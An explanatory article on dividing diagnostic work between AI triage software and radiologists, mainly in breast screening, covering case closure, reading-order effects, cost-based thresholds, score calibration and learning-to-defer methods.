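# Partial and full automation in diagnosis: AI triage followed by expert decisions

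## What it means to automate part of a diagnosis

In partially automated diagnosis, an AI system makes some of the decisions that lead to a diagnosis and clinicians make the rest. The AI is usually software that analyzes a mammogram, chest X-ray or retinal photograph and produces a score for how likely disease is. A hospital can show that score to a radiologist as advice, use it to move urgent scans up the worklist, or let the software report clearly normal scans without a radiologist looking at them.

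Automating part of a diagnosis appeals most where there are many images, little disease and too few specialists. Breast screening is the clearest example and has the strongest evidence. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. They add that screening programmes have too few radiologists and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women.

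### A chain of decisions

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats reading a scan as a sequence of separate decisions: whether the image is normal or abnormal, which condition it probably shows and, where that applies, how severe the condition is. A mammogram goes through much the same sequence. Someone first decides whether anything looks suspicious, and for most women the sequence stops there. For the few with a suspicious image, doctors then work out what the lesion is and, if it is cancer, how far it has advanced.

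Partial automation lies between no automation, where people make every decision in the sequence, and full automation, where the AI completes the task and no person decides any case. Li and colleagues observe that partial automation in radiology naturally runs from coarse to fine, with the AI making a broad first decision and experts making the detailed decisions that remain. The AI may triage cases, sorting them by its score so that they get different handling, for instance by separating normal scans from abnormal ones. Or it may cut a long list of possible findings to a shortlist from which the radiologist chooses.

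A coarse decision has few possible answers, but it can still have serious consequences. A wrong "normal" ends the sequence, so nobody goes on to ask which condition the woman has.

A claim of full automation also means little unless we know where the task begins and ends. Li and colleagues divide a task into a part that AI could in principle do, such as the visual work, and a part that it could not. They call the task fully automated when the AI does all of the first part. By that definition, a clinic could fully automate the reading of mammograms and still employ radiologists to perform biopsies and talk to patients.

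### One hundred thousand mammograms

An invented population makes the vocabulary of screening easier to follow. Suppose 100,000 women each have one screening mammogram (one examination, usually four X-ray images). A cancer is present on 700 of the mammograms, whether or not anyone sees it, and the other 99,300 show none. Prevalence is the share of cases in a group that have the disease, so here it is 0.7%. Real figures are similar. In the studies that the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* covered, prevalence ranged from 0.64% to 0.71% when researchers counted only cancers found at screening, and from 0.71% to 1.22% when they included cancers found later.

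In many European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, which is what the field means by double reading. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest it over reading by one radiologist. In Germany the two work independently, and if either finds the case suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion survives, the programme recalls the woman, meaning that it calls her back for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. (In machine learning "recall" is another word for sensitivity. The two uses have nothing to do with each other.)

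Suppose double reading leads to the recall of 630 of the 700 women with cancer. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it detects, is then 90%. Suppose it also gives a normal result to 96,321 of the 99,300 women without cancer. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it calls healthy, is then 97%.

| Result of double reading | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 630 | 2,979 | 3,609 |
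| Called normal | 70 | 96,321 | 96,391 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

Even at 97% specificity, false alarms far outnumber cancers, and only about one recalled woman in six has the disease. This is because cancer is so rare among the women screened that 3% of those without it is more people than 90% of those with it. The invented figures give 36 recalls and 6.3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. Eisemann and colleagues estimate 38.3 and 5.7 for ordinary double reading in Germany. Overall accuracy would be close to useless as a measure here, since software that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.3% of the time and detect no cancer.

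The 70 women whose cancer both radiologists missed go home with a normal result. Many will later have an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. That period varies by country. England screens every three years, while the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported screening counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a negative screen (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026).

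Most interval cancers are not missed cancers. According to the official English guidance, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, about 3 in every 1,000 women screened develop an interval cancer, which would be 300 women in the invented population. About 240 of them had no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram, about 40 had a cancer that most readers would not have detected, and about 20 had a cancer that most readers would have detected. The 240 are not among the 700. Their interval cancers would occur under any reading method, with or without AI, and a programme has to wait two or three years before it can count them.

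Now the service adds an AI that gives every mammogram a score, and chooses a threshold score. Below the threshold, the AI finalises the case as normal and no expert looks at it (a closed case). Above the threshold, the AI passes the case to the radiologists (a referred case). If 60,000 mammograms fall below the threshold and 20 of them show a cancer, the prevalence among closed cases is 1 in 3,000. The radiologists receive 40,000 mammograms, of which 680 show a cancer. The prevalence among these referred cases is 1.7%, more than twice what it was before the AI was added.

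As a cancer detector, this AI has a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 60%, because it refers 39,320 women without cancer to the radiologists. That specificity may be acceptable for a coarse first decision, where a false positive only leads to a reading, but it would be disastrous for a radiologist, whose false positives lead to women being recalled.

### Automating cases and automating the task

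An AI that closes 60,000 of 100,000 mammogram cases fully automates those 60,000, because no person decides any of those women's cases. It only partially automates the task of reading mammograms, because people still decide the other 40,000. The two descriptions are easy to confuse. A manufacturer could call such a system autonomous while the hospital assures patients that radiologists remain in charge of screening, and neither statement would be false.

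The distinction comes out most clearly in Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They objected that researchers kept comparing an algorithm's average performance with that of doctors, as if the only choice were to automate every case or none. In their view automation includes a further decision, namely which cases the algorithm should take. They divide all cases into a set S, which the algorithm handles alone, and a set T, which goes to people, and look for the division with the smallest total error:

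Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, k) over the cases in T

Here g(x) is the algorithm's error on case x, and f(x, k) is the error that remains when people spend k units of effort on it. A unit may be one doctor's opinion or a stretch of time, and the total effort cannot exceed a fixed budget. Full automation is the special case where T is empty, and no automation is the case where S is empty.

Raghu and colleagues tried this on photographs of the retina from people who may have diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%. The best division of the images between them lowered the error to about 3.5%, although the averages alone would favour full automation. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, but its error rate was far above its average on a small group, which could go to doctors. Without the easy images to grade, doctors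 could also give several opinions on each hard one. The result rests on gradings that doctors had already made. No doctor in the study worked through a set of images from which an algorithm had removed the easy ones, and doctors might perform differently if they did.

In the same framework, a service that shares the common view that a machine's error is worse than a doctor's can multiply g(x) by whatever weight it thinks right. A heavy weight shrinks S, but S can still include cases where the algorithm makes no errors, because g(x) is zero for those cases and weighting doesn't change it.

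An AI that only advises does not automate diagnosis in the strict sense, because it completes no decision. In the German study PRAIM, for example, the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read every one of them. The software also had a safety net, an alert prompting a second look after a radiologist had called a case normal, which the radiologist could accept or reject. The advice may still have changed how radiologists worked. They spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but the tagged examinations were presumably also easier, so the tag cannot explain the whole difference.

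Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the normal tag had closed the case. In this hypothetical version, the software and the threshold are the same, but no radiologist reads the 56.7% tagged normal, which turns advice into partial automation. A description of the software is therefore not enough to tell whether a clinic has automated anything, because that depends on what happens to a case after the score appears.

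*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) prospectively tested this kind of division in a trial of 31,301 women in Spain. In the AI strategy, examinations that the software classed as low risk counted as normal, and radiologists double read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under this strategy, but standard double reading ran alongside it, so radiologists still read the examinations classed as low risk.

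Some designs are harder to classify. In the MASAI trial, the AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. At least one person read every mammogram, so the AI closed no case on its own, but wherever it assigned a single reader it removed a second opinion that the woman would otherwise have had. The July 2026 version of the European Commission's guidelines suggests double reading with AI support over double reading without it, but suggests against replacing double reading with a single reader and an AI. Both recommendations rest on evidence of very low certainty, and neither covers mammograms that no person reads.

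### Levels of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. In breast screening, these would correspond to taking the X-ray, scoring it, choosing between "normal" and "recall", and sending the letter. PRAIM automated much of the analysis and left the choice to radiologists.

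Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Their main criterion for choosing a level of automation was therefore its effect on human performance, with the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision as secondary criteria. This order is relevant to diagnosis, where discussion tends to start with the software's accuracy and often covers nothing else.

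Medicine now has scales of its own, including the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of the procedure codes American doctors use for billing. *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three classes. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without interpreting it, augmentative software derives a score or category that contributes to a patient's care, and autonomous software interprets the data itself. The association revised the definitions in May 2026. The autonomous class has three levels. At level I a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation, at level II the doctor has a reasonable chance to stop the action before it happens, and at level III the software starts the action, which continues unless a doctor intervenes. A closed mammogram whose result letter goes out automatically seems to belong at level II or III, depending on whether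 anyone has time to stop the letter.

In *Standardizing disclosure of artificial intelligence in radiology reports* (2026), Bergui and Stecco adapt the levels of driving automation to these reports. Level 0 is a report that a radiologist writes unaided, and level 5 is full autonomy, which they say has not yet been realised. At level 4, the AI finalises routine reports, such as those on normal mammograms, and radiologists audit a sample.

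Scales like these work well for labelling a product or a single report, but less well for a whole service. The AI that closes 60,000 mammograms and puts a score beside the other 40,000 is autonomous for one group of women and augmentative for the other, so no single level describes it. Li and colleagues use a proportion instead. Their labour substitution ratio is the share of human time spent on the automatable part of a task that an AI of a given accuracy replaces. It is 0 with no automation, 1 with full automation and between the two for coarse-to-fine work. They use the ratio in an economic model of which degree of automation costs a firm least.

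A screening service has to pick a point on that range. It could let the AI close 20,000 of its 100,000 mammograms, or 60,000, or all of them. In principle, the formula of Raghu and colleagues gives the answer, but the service would need to know how often the AI and the radiologists err on each kind of case, and it does not know this in advance. It has the least information about the cases it would most like to hand over. Among the 262,055 examinations that the PRAIM software tagged as normal, Eisemann and colleagues report 45 confirmed cancers, fewer than 2 in 10,000. They could count these cancers only because radiologists had read the examinations anyway. Anyone who designs or approves such a split must decide how much to hand over to the AI, and on what evidence.

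## Choosing where the AI stops and the expert starts

The threshold determines how many cases an AI handles. Before setting it, a service has to choose which decision the AI makes, because that choice determines who, if anyone, can correct the AI's errors. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, gives the main options as letting the AI close normal cases, set the number of readers, replace one reader or mark images for the readers. Services can also use an AI to reorder the queue, offer a shortlist or act as a safety net.

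### Six ways to divide the work

When an AI closes normal cases, one or two radiologists read the rest as before. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AI closed between 20% and 70% of examinations. Some designs add a second threshold near the top of the AI's scoring scale. In a Danish simulation, the AI closed examinations that scored below 5 and automatically recalled women whose examinations scored above 9.989, and two radiologists read the remaining examinations. An automatic recall is less final than a closed case, because doctors interpret the further tests.

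In the MASAI trial, the AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. For scores of 7 and below, a single radiologist had to find any cancer without those marks.

An AI can also replace the second reader. A radiologist and the AI each judge the mammogram, and if they disagree, other readers arbitrate and decide whether to recall the woman. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on the records of 45,602 women from two London centres. They combined the AI's decisions with those the first readers had made years earlier, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated the disagreements. The AI had recalled a woman without cancer in 3,124 of the arbitrated cases,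 and the arbitrators overruled it in 2,307 of them. They could not catch cancers that the AI and the first reader had both missed, because those cases never reached them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes the same limit for photographs of the retina.

Reordering the worklist is common for emergency scans. The AI checks each scan as it arrives and moves suspicious ones up, but radiologists still read every scan. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition, this kind of software may prioritise a scan and notify someone, but it gives no other information from its analysis of the image.

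The AI might narrow forty possible skin conditions to a shortlist of five, and a dermatologist then chooses among them. If the correct condition is not on the shortlist, the dermatologist can still name it, unless the software or a heavy workload discourages looking further.

A safety net acts after the expert has read the case. Eisemann and colleagues report that in PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts among 260,739 women and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have flagged some of them. If the software raises no alert, the woman is no worse off than without it, provided that radiologists do not read less carefully because they expect an alert.

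| Split | The AI decides | People decide | AI errors a person can still catch | AI errors that are final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close normal cases | Which cases are normal | All referred cases | Referring a healthy case | Closing a diseased case |
| Set the number of readers | Whether one or two people read | Every case | A low score for a diseased case, if the single reader spots the disease | None directly, but the case loses its second opinion |
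| Replace the second reader | One of two opinions | The other opinion, and arbitration | A false alarm, or a miss that the first reader catches | A miss that the first reader shares |
| Reorder the queue | Which cases come first | Every case | A wrong priority, once a radiologist reaches the case | The time lost |
| Offer a shortlist | Which findings to offer | Which finding is correct | A wrong suggestion | Omitting the correct finding, if the expert looks no further |
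| Safety net | Whether to ask for a second look | Every case | A false alert | None directly, but without an alert the expert's own miss stands |

"Final" here means that nobody looks at the image again before the result goes out. If the AI clears a woman who has cancer, she may still notice a lump, or the cancer may be detected at her next screen.

The options are much the same outside radiology. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* lists possible uses for software that detects cancer in prostate biopsies: prioritising suspicious samples, triage, and a safety check on pathologists' decisions. It does not settle which use is best.

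### Delaying a case and losing one

In the hypothetical screening population, 60,000 mammograms fell below the threshold, and 20 of them showed cancer. If the service closes these cases automatically, no radiologist sees those 20. If it uses the same software and threshold to reorder the worklist instead, the software makes the same errors, but radiologists read the 60,000 after the other 40,000 and could still find the 20 cancers, though late.

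How late depends on how busy the radiologists are. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled radiology worklists as queues and found that reordering helps most in busy, short-staffed departments. In a later FDA model, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, allowed for several AIs and several diseases. With one radiologist, who finishes the scan in hand before taking the next, and the same average reading time for all scans, their formulas reduce to:

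Average wait for flagged scans = ρS / (1 − ρ₊)

Average wait for other scans = ρS / ((1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ))

Suppose a scan takes an average of 30 minutes to read and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait is 120 minutes. If an AI moves a fifth of the scans to the front of the queue, those scans wait an average of 29 minutes and the others wait 143. The average over all scans is still 120 minutes, because the radiologist reads no faster. A patient whose bleed the AI missed waits an average of 23 minutes longer, but a radiologist still reads the scan.

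Patients can wait longer even if the AI makes no error. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue of brain scans in which one AI checked for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. Neither checked for subarachnoid haemorrhage, another urgent bleed, and patients with this bleed waited considerably longer than they would have without AI.

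A delay can permanently harm a stroke patient. If the radiologist in the example is busy 95% of the time, unflagged scans wait almost 12 hours on average, compared with nine and a half if scans are read in order of arrival. If scans arrive faster than the radiologist can read them, those at the back of the queue may wait indefinitely. Reordering then has nearly the same effect as closing those cases, even though no one decided to close them.

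### Whether the AI and the radiologist should judge the same image

Many AI products show their output to a radiologist who is judging the same image. In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for giving the AI and the radiologist separate roles instead. They reasoned that radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so they sometimes dismiss correct advice (automation neglect) and sometimes follow wrong advice (automation bias).

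In experiments, radiologists have given AI output both too little weight and too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment by Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI separated diseased from healthy cases better than 78% of them did, but using it did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Those figures probably overstate the danger in practice, since the researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

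*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an editorial's three models for dividing work between AI and radiologists. In the AI-first model, the AI does the first part of the work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the image and the AI drafts the report. In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest. A hospital could switch between models, for instance using AI-first for chest X-rays overnight and doctor-first when teaching.

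Only case allocation lets the AI close cases, and the evidence for it is indirect. The two experiments show that joint judgement can work badly, but not that an AI is safe alone on the cases it would take. With no radiologist on those cases, every AI error in them would be final.

The main argument against separation is that radiologists have information the AI lacks. *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* reports complaints from radiologists that AI made poor use of patient information, could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones and mistook the effects of surgery or radiotherapy for cancer. Mistaking treatment effects for cancer produces false alarms, which a radiologist can correct as long as the AI closes only the cases it classifies as normal. The greater danger is a patient with disease whose image looks normal. Sossavi and colleagues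 mention a German centre where recall is mandatory for some findings, such as a lump that can be felt. Software that analyses only the image would not have that information, so a service would need another way to prevent the AI from closing these women's cases.

But context can also mislead. In the London study, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman. Most of these cancers were found only later, 28 between screens and 52 at the next round. Earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, were available for 75.3% of the 93, compared with 50.5% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have been reassured by seeing no change since the last mammogram. In other cases they had good reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 cancers whose location the researchers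 knew.

Some products use earlier images, as the PRAIM software did when it could. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which adding earlier scans did not significantly change the AI's accuracy. A service therefore needs to ask what information a product uses and whether adding more improves its results.

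Some evidence also suggests that people correct an AI more readily than they correct each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI as when it came from a person. But overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

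The opinion piece *Beyond autonomy* argues for AI "teammates" over autonomous systems. But one of its main examples is a study in which experts abandoned correct judgements when the AI disagreed, which seems a better argument for keeping experts and AI apart.

This dispute depends mostly on how many AI errors radiologists correct in the cases the AI would take over. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal. This is partial evidence and suggests that separation is reasonable for those cases, but the count excludes cancers the radiologists missed, and the tag may have made them less watchful.

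### Delaying or withholding the AI's answer

Some designs keep both the AI and the expert on every case but control when, or whether, the expert sees the AI's answer. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared such designs on four tasks: 14 radiologists read knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judged endoscopy videos.

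Under delayed advice ("inhibition" in their terms), the expert commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and may then change their own. Under withheld advice ("displacement"), the expert never sees the AI's answer. If the two answers agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second expert judges the case alone and makes the final decision.

| Share of correct answers | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
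|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI's answer shown at once | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AI's answer delayed | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| AI's answer withheld | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Withholding had the highest accuracy on three tasks, although on spinal X-rays its lead over delay was too small to be significant. Cabitza and colleagues simulated withholding by combining answers that the experts had given before seeing any advice, so no expert worked this way in the study.

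The result is easier to understand as a majority vote between two experts and an AI, in which the second expert votes only if needed. If each expert is right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

H² + 2H(1 − H)A

For knee MRI, with H at 0.76 and A at 0.80, this gives 87%, which matches the simulation. For ECGs, with H at 0.54 and A at 0.70, it gives 64%, which is worse than the AI alone, because two less accurate experts can outvote the AI. For endoscopy, the predicted accuracy was 89% and the simulated accuracy was 85%, perhaps because experts tend to misread the same difficult videos. Withholding also takes more time, because the first expert and the AI disagreed on 32% of the knee scans, and each of those needed a second expert.

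Delaying the AI's answer can make good advice less useful, even though it seems a natural safeguard against automation bias. On knee MRI, experts who saw the AI's answer late were barely more accurate than experts without AI, while those who saw it immediately were much more accurate.

Screening programmes already use versions of these designs. The PRAIM safety net is delayed advice that appears only after a "normal" decision. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case with the top risk score of 10 then went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the result. In the London study, the AI replaced a reader, and the arbitrators saw its marks on the images, so it could still influence how they settled disagreements.

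### Matching the split to the service

Letting the AI close cases works best when disease is rare. In the invented screening population, about 1 in 3,000 closed cases was a cancer. Suppose instead that one in five patients at a clinic is ill, and the clinic's AI also detects 97% of disease and clears 60% of healthy people. Of 100,000 patients, the AI would close 48,600 cases, and 600 of those patients, or 1 in 81, would have the disease. The clinic would do better to use the AI to order its queue or as a safety net.

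The harm from a miss depends partly on how soon it could be corrected. A woman whose mammogram the AI wrongly closed will normally have another in two or three years, and symptoms may bring her to a doctor sooner, though these are poor safeguards against a fast-growing cancer. A patient whose emergency scan was wrongly closed has no scheduled repeat and depends on a doctor at the bedside doubting the result. For emergency scans, letting the AI reorder the expert's queue is therefore much easier to justify than letting it close cases.

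Later checks also affect the number of false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues describe some simulated designs without arbitration, in which a woman is recalled if either the radiologist or the AI flags her mammogram as suspicious. This saves the arbitrators' time, but it moves the work to the assessment clinic and leaves more healthy women waiting for further tests.

A service short of staff needs to know which staff it lacks before it replaces a reader with AI. In the British simulation *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing the second reader cut ordinary readings by 46% but raised arbitrations by 60%. Total reading time still fell by 32%, counting an arbitration as five readings. But some services let radiographers do ordinary readings and not arbitrations. If such a service is short of radiologists, it could save about a third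 of its reading time and still make the shortage worse. The increase in arbitrations also depends on local rules. In the London study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall.

Closing cases can reduce both reading and arbitration, since a closed case needs neither. Varying the number of readers saves hours but still requires a person for every image, so it is little use to a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night. Reordering cases saves no reading time, so it cannot help a department whose backlog grows every week.

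## Setting the score below which no expert looks

A service that lets an AI close cases has to choose the score below which no expert reads the case. The right score depends on how much an expert's reading of a case with that score is worth compared with what it costs.

Suppose a mammogram has a probability p of showing cancer, and radiologists would find a share d of such cancers. If a miss does harm H and reading the mammogram costs c, the reading prevents an expected harm of p × d × H. The service should close the case when

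p × d × H < c, which means when p < c / (d × H)

In an invented example, reading a mammogram costs $10, a missed cancer costs $50,000 and radiologists find 80% of the cancers. The cut-off is then a cancer probability of $10 / (0.8 × $50,000), or 1 in 4,000. The software's fee does not affect the cut-off, because the software scores every mammogram whether or not a radiologist reads it.

A reading can also do harm, because radiologists recall some healthy women. If they would recall a share f of the healthy women with this score, and each false recall costs R in tests and worry, the service should close the case when

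p × d × H < c + (1 − p) × f × R

With f at 1% and R at 1,000, closing a case saves about 10 in false recalls as well as the 10 for the reading, which raises the cut-off to about 1 in 2,000. The saving from false recalls is this large because nearly everyone with a low score is healthy.

H is the extra harm of finding the cancer later instead of now, and doubling its value halves the cut-off. It is the hardest figure to set because any number for it includes a judgement about what health is worth.

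### The last cases closed

The rule applies to the case just below the threshold, so a service that looks only at the average closed case will close too many. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* gives counts from 99,489 examinations in Norway, where radiologists had detected 688 cancers at screening. Subtracting the counts at one hypothetical threshold from those at the next shows how many more cancers each step would have missed. The last column uses the invented harm of 50,000 per miss and leaves out d because radiologists had found all of these cancers.

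| Examinations closed at each step | Number | Detected cancers among them | Rate | Expected harm per examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 5 | 55,150 | 15 | 1 in 3,677 | 13.6 |
| Scores 6 and 7 | 15,297 | 6 | 1 in 2,550 | 19.6 |
| Scores 8 and 9, densest breasts | 1,268 | 2 | 1 in 634 | 79 |
| Scores 8 and 9, second-densest group | 4,904 | 10 | 1 in 490 | 102 |

If closing a case saves only the 10 for reading, none of these steps is worthwhile. If it saves 20, the first step is clearly worthwhile, the second is barely worthwhile, and the last two are far from worthwhile. This is hard to see from the totals: closing all four groups would remove 77.0% of the reading and lose 4.8% of the detected cancers, but 12 of the 33 lost cancers come from the last 6,172 examinations.

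The estimate in the second step is based on only six cancers, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 1,200.

A service may have only a few thresholds to choose from. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which the vendor had fixed the software's four thresholds in advance. The researchers ran the software as an extra reader at one threshold and used the same data to simulate another that flagged fewer women. A service that closes cases without an expert could similarly start with a low cut-off and simulate a higher one. Radiologists would still read the cases just above the low cut-off, and their findings would show what the higher one would have missed.

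### Turning a score into a probability

The rule requires a probability, and an AI score is usually not one. If a score is calibrated, about 1 in 2,000 of the cases given a probability of 1 in 2,000 have the disease. Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks are poorly calibrated. Poor calibration does not matter if the service only wants to rank cases, but the service cannot use a ranking alone to find where the risk passes 1 in 2,000.

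The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is to group past cases by score and use the share with disease in each group. For a rare disease, this takes a lot of data. If the risk near the threshold is 1 in 2,000, a service would need about 20,000 past mammograms with scores in that range to expect ten cancers.

A score calibrated at one service also may not be calibrated at another. Suppose disease is twice as common at a second service, but diseased images look the same at both services, as do healthy ones. A score that corresponds to a 1 in 2,000 chance of disease at the first service then corresponds to about 1 in 1,000 at the second, so copying the threshold would double the risk in the highest-scoring case closed without an expert looking.

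A service must also estimate d for cases with low scores, where the cancers may be unusually subtle. If radiologists would find only 20% of these cancers, the first cut-off rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000, because a reading that rarely finds the cancer has little value. Worse radiologists therefore justify closing riskier cases, though a service in that position might do better to improve the reading. Estimating d requires following women up, because the radiologists' own results leave out the cancers they missed.

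### From a fixed cost to the expert's own error

The oldest formal version of the rule treats the expert as a fixed cost. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace this line of research to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under the reject rule, an AI that may decline to answer minimises

P(AI answers and is wrong) + c × P(AI declines)

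Here an error costs 1 and declining to answer costs c. The expected cost of answering is one minus the AI's confidence, so the AI should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. In the invented service, a reading costs 0.0002 times as much as a miss, so the AI may call a mammogram normal only if it is at least 99.98% sure. This means a cancer risk of at most 1 in 5,000, the same cut-off that the cost rule gives for a radiologist who finds every cancer and never recalls a healthy woman.

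Real experts err, and they err more on some cases than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the expert's own error and called the result learning to defer. Their system minimises the sum, over all cases, of

(1 − s) × AI's loss + s × (expert's loss + γ)

where s is 1 if the AI passes the case to the expert and 0 if it answers, and γ is an optional charge for passing. They proved that this becomes the reject rule if the expert's loss is the same on every case. Their example of the difference is a melanoma without pigment. An AI that is often wrong about these tumours would pass them on under the reject rule. If the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the AI should answer in spite of its doubt.

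Raghu and colleagues divided the retinal photographs between the doctors and the algorithm by ranking them on the doctors' estimated error minus the algorithm's, and giving the algorithm those with the largest differences. To estimate the doctors' errors, they trained a network to predict whether doctors would disagree about a photograph. Disagreement is easy to record, but it misses cases where the doctors agree and are all wrong. A cancer that every radiologist misses, for example, would look like an easy case. The gains were much larger when Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by the actual errors, which no service knows beforehand.

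Ranking the photographs by the algorithm's own uncertainty gave an error-free group of 35%, and ranking them with the error predictors gave 44%, but a group with no errors in a test set can still carry risk. If a test finds no misses among n closed cases, the true miss rate could still be about 3 in n. A service would need 12,000 closed cases without a miss to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 4,000 are diseased.

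Mozannar and Sontag objected to training the AI first and working out the division afterwards. A model of limited capacity that tries to do well on every case may do well on none, when it could have specialised in the cases where the expert is weak. They therefore trained both parts together, by treating "pass to the expert" as one more answer the model can give. In its simplest form, their system minimises

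P(AI decides and is wrong) + P(expert decides and is wrong)

and the best rule is to pass a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later work showed that their training method can fail to find a perfect division of the cases even when the model is capable of one.

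A more serious fault for screening is that the simplest form treats a missed cancer and a false recall as equal errors. With d at 80% and f at 1%, a radiologist is more likely to be right than an automatic "normal" only when the risk of cancer exceeds 1 in 81. The average risk in the invented population was 1 in 143, so this rule would close the average woman's case without a radiologist reading it. A screening service would have to use Mozannar and Sontag's general form, which allows for unequal harms and a cost per reading.

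### CoDoC and its successors

Hospitals often buy an AI that they cannot retrain, which rules out training both parts together. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC for this situation (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). The system learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis in each past case. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians would do better on a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, using weights the service chooses. It smooths these estimates so that a few unusual cases cannot determine the threshold.

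In a simulation on the records of 25,856 British women, sending the uncertain cases to double reading would have cut readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman and recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000, with the same cancer detection rate. The simulation used an older AI and mammograms from 2012 to 2015, so it is weak evidence of what a service would gain today.

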